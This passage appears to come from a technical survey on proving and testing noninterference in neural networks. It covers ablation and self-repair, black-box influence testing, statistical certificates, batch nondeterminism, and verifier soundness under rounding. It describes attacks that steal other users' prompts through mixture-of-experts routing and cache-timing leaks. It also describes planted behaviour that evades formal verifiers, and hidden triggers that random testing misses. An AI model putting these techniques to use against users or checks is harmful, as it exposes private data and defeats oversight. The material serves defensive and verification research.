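Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m = 4. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−2) = −4, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false partner instead of just removing its signal. On the false statement the dose is 4, which strengthens the signal for the right answer. A researcher who tested only false statements would find no harm and could wrongly conclude that the neuron is unimportant. Setting the neuron to its average value brings the dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for pairs with a small Δ.

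### Components that compensate

Ablating a component can also have little effect because other components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the word the model originally preferred. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less.

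McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs y = x + f, where the component x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. Setting x to 0 makes the backup supply u, so y doesn't change, although x normally provides the whole output. Patching in a different value reveals the influence. If u = 2 and we set x to 3, then y = 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 2. A backup that added u − x would compensate for every value of x. The component x would then have no influence on the output, but only as long as nobody removed or retrained the backup.

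Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found that the amount repaired varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from normalisation, the step that divides each vector by its size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by its size leaves the other contributions larger than before.

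Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how some of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small compensate when others are removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help produce the name. The right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

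Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that never matters, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish them. Their method measures each head's ablation effect with the name mover heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by the increase. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. But the researcher must already know which components to remove. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

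Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that a backup switches on after ablation. They varied the strength of their intervention on the neurons that carry the true-or-false answer and measured 81 downstream neurons and similar components. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the intervention's strength, and 52 of the 68 opposed the signal. Suppose a neuron adds 4λ to the right answer's margin and a later component adds −3λ, where λ is 1 in normal operation and 0 under ablation. Ablation then lowers the margin by only 1, although the neuron itself contributes 4 and nothing has switched on. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that a layer's correction grows roughly linearly with a disturbance to its input. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one task at one position in the text, so some backups may still switch on after ablation.

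Restoring heads can expose redundancy that disabling them one at a time misses. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, disabling one changes nothing, but restoring either one on a prompt where neither is active produces the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when the answer needs both heads, disabling either one removes the answer, but restoring only one has no effect.

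Another check is to remove a circuit and search again for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for a circuit that handles the concept of animacy, and found almost no replacement. It concludes only that its search method found no strong, compact backup, since a backup could be spread over many more connections or appear only with different data.

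### Systems that the tester can't inspect

Some testers can't overwrite activations or even restart the system. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem for websites, such as when testing whether Google uses a visitor's gender to choose advertisements. The tester can choose some inputs and see some outputs, but can't read the code or return the system to an earlier state. Each visit may also change how the system treats the next one.

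Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method can give certain answers in this setting. If a tester concludes from a sequence of advertisements that gender influenced them, the tester would wrongly conclude the same about a system that shows that sequence whatever anyone enters. A conclusion of no influence could also be wrong, because another system could match every observation so far and still respond differently to an input that the tester didn't try.

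Tschantz and colleagues also prove that a system violates noninterference exactly when the secret inputs have a causal effect on the public outputs while the public inputs stay fixed. Testers can therefore use randomised experiments, as in medicine. Suppose we create ten browser profiles and randomly make five female and five male. If all five female profiles see a certain advertisement and no male profile does, gender probably matters. There are 252 ways to choose five profiles from ten, so if gender had no effect, the chance that the five profiles shown the advertisement would be exactly the female ones is 1 in 252, or 0.4 percent. They recommend this calculation, called a permutation test, because it needs no model of how the website works.

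The experiment can provide strong evidence of influence, but failing to find a difference may only mean that it used too few profiles. Tschantz and colleagues leave the detection of noninterference to future work. A positive result also applies to the system and its surroundings together. For example, Google might pass the visitor's gender to an advertiser, whose response then changes what Google shows.

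A researcher who has a model's weights can restart the model and fix its random draws, so a single pair of runs proves an influence if changing only the factor being tested changes the output. Outputs alone still can't prove that there is no influence unless the researcher can try every input. Testing is harder for a customer of a hosted chatbot, because the provider may update the model or store earlier conversations between two tests.

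### How much a run of unchanged outputs proves

Sampling can still limit how often an influence shows up. Suppose we draw public inputs at random, draw two values of the source for each, and compare the outputs. If the output changes in a fraction θ of such cases, the chance of seeing no change in n independent samples is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

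If the output doesn't change in any of 3,000 samples, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that θ is below about 0.1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million samples.

This limit applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Three thousand rewordings of one prompt are not 3,000 independent samples of what users type. A rate just under 0.1 percent could still mean nearly 1,000 changed answers for a service that handles a million requests a day.

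The limit gives no protection against someone who chooses the inputs. For example, a hidden trigger might consist of five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Five random tokens match it with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁴, so random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can type it.

### Error bounds that allow early stopping

The calculation above assumes that we fix the number of samples in advance. But researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. Each check is another chance to be misled, so the overall risk of error can rise well above 5 percent.

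*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The method draws an input from one stated distribution and an intervention from another, runs the model and records a score between 0 and 1. The score might be 1 if two networks disagree and 0 if they agree, or it might be the share of a behaviour that patching restores. The bounds give an interval for the average score over both distributions.

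For a fixed number of samples n and a permitted error probability δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 2.5 percentage points when n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05. To allow checking the result repeatedly as samples accumulate, Asiaee first divides δ among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, but the share for n = 3,000 is so small that the margin there grows to 5.8 points.

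A second construction, based on betting, is usually much tighter. Suppose we want to test the hypothesis that two networks disagree 10 percent of the time. We start with capital of 1 and bet against this figure in a game that would be fair if it were true. The chance that our capital ever reaches 20 would then be at most 1 in 20, so if it does, we can reject the figure with 95 percent confidence. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 agreements in a row take it past 20. When Asiaee compared a network with an identical copy, the betting method needed 64 samples to certify at least 90 percent agreement, whereas the Hoeffding version needed 889. A test with a fixed sample size would need only 29 agreements in a row, so the option to stop early roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

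The result depends heavily on the distribution of interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a digit classifier by keeping only the 256 of 512 neurons in one layer whose activations varied most. The test swapped some of these neurons' values between images in both the original and compressed networks, then compared their predictions. When each neuron had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99 percent of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify at least 90 percent agreement. When the chance was 50 percent, they agreed only 69 percent of the time.

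Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming Mary or John. The experiment ran the model on a corrupted prompt and copied in the activations of selected heads from the correct prompt. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97 percent of the original margin on average, and 102 samples were enough to certify at least 90 percent. Three name movers alone restored 96 percent. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, however, removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 11 percent. The model keeps most of its margin without these heads, so a high recovery score doesn't show that other heads have no influence.

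A researcher may also oversample interventions that seem likely to fail. The method then gives those cases less weight, so the certificate still applies to the original distribution. However, in one comparison this raised the number of samples needed for certification from 64 to 131.

Each certificate covers one claim chosen in advance. Someone who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and reports those with no effect has 144 chances to be wrong and must allow for them. Dividing the 5 percent chance of error equally among the heads raises the number of unchanged samples needed for the 0.1 percent limit from about 3,000 to 8,000 per head.

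### Circuits that survive changes to the data

Another weakness of circuit research is that a few different examples can lead to a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

- Make 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
- Run the discovery method on each version.
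- Include a component if more than a share τ of the runs select it, exclude it if more than τ leave it out, and otherwise abstain.

The certificate covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For image networks, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. To see why this works, suppose somebody replaces one image. In 60 percent of the random versions, the procedure deletes that image anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 40 points, from above 95 to above 55 percent, which is still a majority.

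Anani and colleagues' theorem states that the procedure's own decision can't change, but this argument proves less than that. Suppose a discovery method always selects a component unless one new image is present. Adding that image lowers the share of runs that select the component from 100 to 60 percent. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95 percent threshold, so the procedure would now abstain. The certificate therefore guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the majority stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the procedure returns an identical circuit.

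Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 Small and three image classifiers: two ResNets and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). On ResNet-101, certified circuits for 100 image classes kept 34 percent of the channels and recognised 95 percent of the images in their class. Ordinary circuits kept 70 percent of the channels and recognised 83 percent of the images. On deliberately difficult photographs, certified circuits recognised 94 percent and ordinary circuits 60 percent, compared with 7 percent for the full network. Each test used only images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100 percent. The scores therefore don't measure whether a circuit can tell its class from others.

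For GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for the Mary-and-John task used 13 percent of the model's 32,491 connections, and the ordinary circuit used 30 percent. Both answered every standard test prompt correctly. The certificates for the three language tasks covered between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The largest of these numbers came from deleting each prompt with probability p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt in each random version of the set and none in 37 percent of versions. Those certificates therefore mostly reflect which connections the discovery method selects from one or two prompts.

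A stable decision can also be wrong. For GPT-2, Anani and colleagues used the discovery method EAP-IG, which scores connections by gradients. Gong and colleagues tested whether its scores could identify backup heads, which take over when another head fails. The scores ranked a random backup above a random other head only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anani and colleagues' procedure could therefore reliably exclude backup heads.

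### The case for experimental evidence

The next table compares these certificates with a solver proof. Only the solver proof covers every input in a region, and none of the others certifies noninterference.

| Evidence | What may vary | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 samples, no change | Inputs and source values from one distribution | With 95% confidence, the output changes in less than about 0.1% of cases |
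| Asiaee | Inputs and interventions from two stated distributions | With a chosen confidence, the average score lies in the interval whenever testing stops |
| Anani and colleagues | Datasets within r edits of the original | With 99.9% confidence, most discovery runs still select, or still omit, each certified component |
| Hadad and colleagues | Every input in a region | The circuit's output stays within δ of the network's |

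Experiments are still practical on models far too large for solvers. Hadad and colleagues' proofs took minutes even for small networks, while Anani and colleagues' procedure took 2.4 seconds per class on ResNet-101. That is only 2.4 times as long as a single run of the discovery method, because the procedure reuses the scores for each image.

Experiments can also refute false claims quickly. For one compressed network that agreed with the original about 55 percent of the time, Asiaee needed a median of 88 random samples to show that agreement was below 70 percent. Since one pair of differing runs refutes exact noninterference, it makes sense to search for such a pair before running a solver for hours to find a proof.

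Tests can also support a proof by checking its assumptions on the actual software, as Russinovich's substitution tests did for the theorem about masked text.

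## Influence through arithmetic, batching and timing in deployed systems

A proof about a network's formula can fail when a computer runs the network, because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, N(p, s) = p + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s outputs p for every s. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working left to right with p = 1, it outputs 1 when s = 0 but 0 when s = 100,000,000, so s influences the output.

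Servers process several users' requests together and reuse earlier results, so one user's request can change another user's answer or how long it takes to arrive. The network's formula doesn't include these influences.

### Rounding and batch size

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

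- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors divide long sums among many cores, which changes the order of addition. The exact sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2. A single core that adds the terms from left to right gets 1. If one core adds the first two terms and another adds the last two, they get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, so the total is 0.

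Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes language models' varying answers mainly to changes in batch size, which change the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which cores finish, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical bits every time. When the batch is large, a kernel, a program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

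This violates noninterference between users, but Ann can't learn much from it. According to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the differences come from the order in which a kernel adds Ann's own numbers, not from the values in Bob's request. If her answer changes, she may learn something about how busy the server is, but not what Bob wrote. The quantisation leak that Küchler and colleagues found is more serious in this respect because Bob's values affect the rounding of Ann's.

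Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding rarely changes any particular token. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most probable token for 1.0 percent of prompts. But an answer can contain hundreds of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can affect all that follow. When Gond and colleagues compared answers from Llama-3.1-8B with and without other requests in the batch, the answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After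 that, they diverged almost immediately.

Server load can change a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text of the solution changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

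Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three kinds of operation in a transformer that add up many numbers. These kernels always add a request's numbers in the same order. If an attention head has to combine information from 1,000 positions, an ordinary kernel might divide them into two groups of 500 or four groups of 250, depending on how many cores it needs to keep busy. A batch-invariant kernel can use groups of 256 every time, with the last 232 positions in a smaller group.

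With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time to generate 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version the same month. An early edition of vLLM's *batch invariance* guide listed only NVIDIA's newer data-centre processors, but vLLM now also supports older NVIDIA models and some from AMD and Intel. The operator has to switch the mode on, so a customer can't assume a vLLM server uses it.

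DeepSeek (2026) built batch-invariant kernels for use throughout its DeepSeek-V4 models. For attention it uses two kernels, one that handles each sequence on a single core and another that spreads a sequence over several cores. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result. DeepSeek reports that the overhead is negligible.

The slowdown has been greater in general-purpose servers. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests in SGLang. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415. Their method generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes the latest ones in a batch of fixed shape before releasing them to the user. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last match.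 More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need reproducible answers can skip the check.

Another solution is to fix the shape of every batch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that many ordinary kernels are already position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result in any slot of the batch if the batch's shape stays the same. A server can therefore fill empty slots with padding to keep the shape fixed. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that fixing the shape raised vLLM's response time by 5.4 to 6.9 percent, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

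Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, but that the server chooses between them, and sets options such as the number of splits, according to the batch. Their tool, Detent, applies information-flow analysis, for which they cite Denning's 1976 work, to the code that makes these choices. It treats the batch as a source that must not influence the result, traces every dependence, including those through branches, and finds the smallest set of values that would block all the paths if they were constants. For one attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, this code has 8,076 values, and fixing three of them is enough.

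With these values tuned for each workload, Detent's median time per token was 8 to 11 percent higher than that of the ordinary servers. The built-in deterministic modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent. The analysis proves only that the batch can't affect the choice of kernel. It assumes that each kernel is itself batch-invariant, so Xin and colleagues also compared output bits in 26 situations with different neighbours, positions and saved data. Detent passed every test on the two main models, while ordinary SGLang failed nine on Llama-3.1-70B and five on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

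Such checks matter more now that AI agents write kernels. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published agent-written kernels that process batches and found that 19 weren't batch-invariant. One of these calculated its number of splits from the batch size. Their tool searches the code for forbidden dependences, then runs the same request in different batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. Adding it to three kernel-writing agents raised the share of batch-invariant kernels from 68 to 92 percent and kept 92 percent of the speed-up. But a kernel that passes at the tested batch sizes could still fail at another.

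*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can also change a language model's responses. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on one type of processor but passed on others, even with batch invariance switched on.

### Tokens that compete for an expert

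In some mixture-of-experts models, one request can affect another even in exact arithmetic. Many tokens may prefer the same expert, so some designs balance the work by giving each expert a capacity, the largest number of tokens it may process from a batch. When an expert is full, a token that prefers it either goes to a different expert or skips the step, in which case the residual stream carries it unchanged to the next layer.

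Suppose expert 1 can process at most two tokens and takes them in batch order. Bob's two tokens come before Ann's one. Ann's token has the value 2 and is routed to expert 1, which would add 0.5.

| Experts that Bob's tokens prefer | Tokens that expert 1 processes | Ann's value after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Bob's first and Ann's | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | Both of Bob's | 2 |

Bob's choice of words has changed Ann's result, even though the length of his request is the same in both cases.

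Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed on Mixtral-8×7B that changing the other prompts in a batch can change the model's answer to one prompt. The standard model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can take, so they added a limit. Their batch contained eight prompts of 12 tokens each, and each expert could take at most 38 of the 96 tokens. One prompt asked for 1 + 1. By changing the other seven, they made "1" a more probable answer than "2".

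The search for such prompts failed when each expert could take at least half the batch, and also when the order of the requests was randomised. Neither result proves there is no influence, because a better search might succeed. Setting each expert's capacity to the size of the whole batch removes this channel, since every expert then has room for every token.

The same competition can reveal private text. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the entire batch. Whether Ann's token gets a place depends on how it ranks against Bob's, so her output contains information about his text. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words using the first two blocks of Mixtral with this kind of routing. They assumed an attacker who has a copy of the model, controls the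 order of the batch and can repeatedly share a batch with the same secret, a combination an ordinary customer would rarely have.

A model has no such channel if each token chooses its own experts and the experts have no capacity limit. DeepSeek-V4's guarantee of batch invariance also excludes it, because a token dropped by an expert would produce different bits. But newer methods for speeding up models can reintroduce the channel. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes adding capacity limits at inference. In Mixtral, dropping 12 percent of the tokens sent to overloaded experts made the model 85 percent faster.

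Other methods choose the experts for the whole batch. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) describes one that estimates how much each expert would contribute across all the tokens and loads only those with the highest totals. If the preferred expert for Ann's token isn't loaded, the token uses the next loaded expert on its list. Bob's words therefore help determine which experts process Ann's. In one setting, the method made Qwen3-30B-A3B 60 percent faster and kept average accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the original. As with rounding, a steady average doesn't show that individual answers are independent of other requests. *XShare* (2026) tested another form of expert sharing on GPT-OSS 120B, with batches that mixed requests from four benchmarks.

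These are research methods, and their publication doesn't show that commercial services use them. A customer who needs isolation would have to ask the provider how it routes tokens. A label checker like the one by Küchler and colleagues should flag these designs, because the choice of experts depends on every request in the batch.

### Response time as an output

If an observer can measure response time, the definition of noninterference has to include the running time t(x):

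for all x and x′: x_P = x′_P implies N(x) = N(x′) and t(x) = t(x′).

Cryptographers call a program constant-time if its running time does not depend on secret values. The time may still vary with public information, such as the length of the input. In practice, they usually require any two runs with the same public input to take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, and they avoid processor instructions whose duration depends on secret values. These conditions are easier to check than running time itself, which varies with the hardware and its workload.

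A single pass through an ordinary transformer comes close to meeting these conditions, because it performs the same operations on the same weights for every input of a given size. A mixture-of-experts model doesn't, because the text determines which weights it loads. Abbasi and colleagues note that the time for each step depends mainly on how many different experts the batch uses. Suppose Ann's and Bob's tokens each use eight experts. The server loads eight experts if the two sets are identical, but 16 if they don't overlap. Ann's response time can therefore depend on the content of Bob's request.

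Loading a fixed number of experts for each batch, as Abbasi and colleagues do, makes the loading time more regular but lets one user's prompt change the values in another user's answer. Computing every expert for every token would avoid both the variation in loading time and this influence between users. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer, this would require 16 times as much expert computation.

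Shared caches are another source of timing differences. DeepSeek saves the attention data from earlier prompts on disk, so when a new request begins with the same text, the server can load that data instead of computing it again, and the answer starts sooner. Suppose a long contract takes two seconds to process but 0.2 seconds to load. If all customers share the cache, a short delay suggests that another customer has recently submitted the same contract, although network traffic and server load also affect the delay.

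A provider can prevent cache timing from leaking information between customers by giving each customer a separate cache. It can still share cached data for text that isn't secret, such as standing instructions that every customer receives. Holding back every answer until a fixed time would also hide the timing difference, but users would lose the faster responses.

Cached data can also change the words of an answer by changing how sums are rounded. Thinking Machines Lab describes a kernel that processes positions in blocks of 32. If 80 of 128 positions are cached and the kernel handles them separately from the other 48, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the rest. Without cached data it needs four blocks, so it groups the additions differently. A batch-invariant server therefore has to use the same grouping whether or not it finds cached data.

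Other requests can affect how long a response takes even when they can't affect its text. With Gond and colleagues' method, the final text doesn't depend on other requests, but they can affect whether it needs a correction, which delays it. More generally, a busy server is slower. To prevent other requests from affecting timing, the provider would have to reserve processing time for each customer and leave any unused time idle, much as the seL4 scheduler gives each partition fixed time slots.

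### Proofs that assume exact arithmetic

Rounding also affects what a verifier's proof guarantees. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to claims that two verifiers had certified. Their method required the verifier and the deployed network to use different numerical precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that proofs can also fail when the precision is the same but the order of additions differs.

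Szász and colleagues took a classifier for handwritten digits that was about 98 percent accurate and added a neuron that sums a fixed list of numbers. The sum depends on how the computer does the addition, as with 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, and it determines whether the classifier behaves normally or gives wrong answers. On a graphics processor, one version was right on 0.11 percent of the images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed them ten at a time, so testing it only in batches of ten would not have revealed the problem.

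They then used ten set-ups of well-known verifiers to check such networks on 100 images. Three of the set-ups were of β-CROWN, a method that α,β-CROWN builds on. A verifier that covers every possible deployment should certify none of these images.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy case | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, intermediate case | 6 of 10 |
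| Order of addition, hard case | 10 of 10 |

In the hard case, very few orders of operations trigger the planted behaviour. None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered it, so the classifier kept its normal accuracy of about 98 percent. They argue that verifiers should still find the behaviour, because it is difficult to know every order a complex system might use.

A verifier that rounds carefully can still be wrong about a deployed program that adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a 32-bit floating-point program adds 4, 4, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000. From left to right, every step is exact and the result is 8. A verifier that follows this order and rounds its bounds outward at each step concludes that the result lies in [8, 8]. But if the deployed program starts with 100,000,000, then adds each 4 and finally −100,000,000, both 4s are lost to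 rounding and the result is 0. This is outside the verifier's bounds, even though they are correct for exact arithmetic and for the verifier's own order.

We can extend a proof to the deployed network if we can limit its rounding error. Let r(x) be the deployed output, and suppose it always lies within ρ of the exact output N(x), whatever order the computer uses. If N has approximate noninterference with tolerance δ, then for any two inputs with the same public part

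|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ δ + 2ρ.

A standard bound on the error of a 32-bit sum of n terms, in any order, is roughly (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 terms no larger than 1 in absolute value, the bound is about 0.06. For the four terms 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, it is about 36, although the actual error can't be close to that large. Errors also pass through many layers, so a useful ρ is easier to obtain for small networks whose values stay moderate.

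A more precise approach is to verify the finite arithmetic itself. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for a deployed program if the verifier uses the program's precision, rounding rules and exact order of addition. If the order may vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which they suspect is computationally intractable in general. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order, so they could help verification as well as reproducibility. But the main work on these kernels so far has been for language models, which are far too large for current verifiers.

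Designers can also use whole-number arithmetic, where addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as multiples of a fixed unit, as a way to keep rounding errors within known limits. The logic-gate networks that Kresse and colleagues verified avoid the issue because they compute only with bits.

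Proofs based on a missing path are less vulnerable to rounding. If no operation combines the source with the numbers that lead to the output, two runs that differ only in the source round the same numbers. They get the same bits as long as the source doesn't affect the order of the arithmetic. Russinovich's substitution tests checked this for masked text by comparing bits, which is stricter than allowing a small tolerance that could hide a real but weak influence.

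## Why trained dense networks resist these proofs

Solvers can prove noninterference for small classifiers but not for language models. One reason is that no known method decides noninterference efficiently for every network. Another is that most trained networks are dense, so a proof has to account for a huge number of small influences.

### How hard it is to decide noninterference

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how much work they can require. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". A choice that works is the certificate.

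A question is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a certificate that can be checked quickly. Wurm proves that noninterference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, which means that it is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other question there. So no algorithm can decide it quickly for all networks unless P = NP, which would mean that every question whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be answered quickly. Most researchers doubt that P = NP, but the question remains open.

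To show that noninterference is in co-NP, Wurm turns it into a question about whether two networks are equivalent. From a network N with public input p and secret input s, we build two networks that each read p and two secrets:

N₁(p, s, s′) = N(p, s) and N₂(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′)

Noninterference can be checked by comparing N with a copy in which the component, input or side channel being tested is held constant. The two networks agree on every input exactly when N has noninterference. If they disagree on some input, a certificate can list which ReLUs are on in each network for that input. With those on/off states fixed, both networks are linear, and a computer can quickly find an input on which their outputs differ.

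To show that the question is as hard as any in co-NP, Wurm turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose output is constant exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. All inputs are secret, so noninterference simply means that the output never changes. Each variable gets one input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network then works in three steps:

- It computes 2z − 1 for "a" and 1 − 2z for "not a", replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
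- For each clause, it adds the values of the three parts and replaces any total above 1 with 1.
- It adds up the clauses to get M and outputs ReLU(M − (m − 1)), where m is the number of clauses.

If some choice of values satisfies all m clauses, M reaches m and the output is 1. When every input is ½, all the parts are 0 and so is the output, so a satisfiable formula gives a network that isn't constant. If every choice fails at least one clause, M is at most m − 1 and the output is always 0. Inputs other than 0 and 1 don't change this, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers M.

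The same idea works for shorter clauses. The formula "a and not a" has two clauses, but 2z − 1 and 1 − 2z can't both be positive, so M never exceeds 1 and the output ReLU(M − 1) is always 0. For the formula "a", the output is 1 at z = 1 and 0 at z = 0. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with about 1,200 nodes, so a quick method for deciding noninterference would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

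### Tolerances, triggers and faulty weights

Wurm considers exact noninterference the wrong requirement for a trained model, but the proposed alternative is harder to check. The alternative requires that for every output of one population there is a nearby output of the other. Combining "for every" with "there is" puts the problem one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems. Wurm conjectures that the problem is as hard as any at that level.

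Tolerance itself doesn't cause the extra difficulty. If we compare pairs of runs and require |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| ≤ δ, the condition contains only "for every", so Wurm's general lemma keeps the problem in co-NP. It is still hard, because the network built from a satisfiable formula outputs both 0 and 1, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.5 would have to solve 3-SAT.

Searching for hidden triggers is harder than checking noninterference. It requires deciding whether some patch forces a chosen class on every input that contains it. Wurm proves that when the patch's values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for the level of the polynomial hierarchy just above NP and co-NP. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method that makes a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier can solve every case.

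Many practical detectors search over all real numbers instead of a finite list, and Wurm shows how this can cause false alarms. In a network built from a formula, an input of ½ makes both "a" and "not a" count as false. No patch of 0s and 1s can do this, so the search may find a trigger that nobody could use.

The source of influence can also be a fault in the memory that stores the weights. If a network has no ReLUs and its weights are fixed, its output is a linear function of its inputs, and the usual verification questions are quick to answer. If its weights can vary, the output contains products of unknowns, such as w₁w₂x. Wurm proves that deciding whether such faults can cause an unsafe output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This remains true even if each weight can vary only slightly. The proof requires some weights to be shared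 by two connections, as in convolutional layers.

### Rounded arithmetic and transformers

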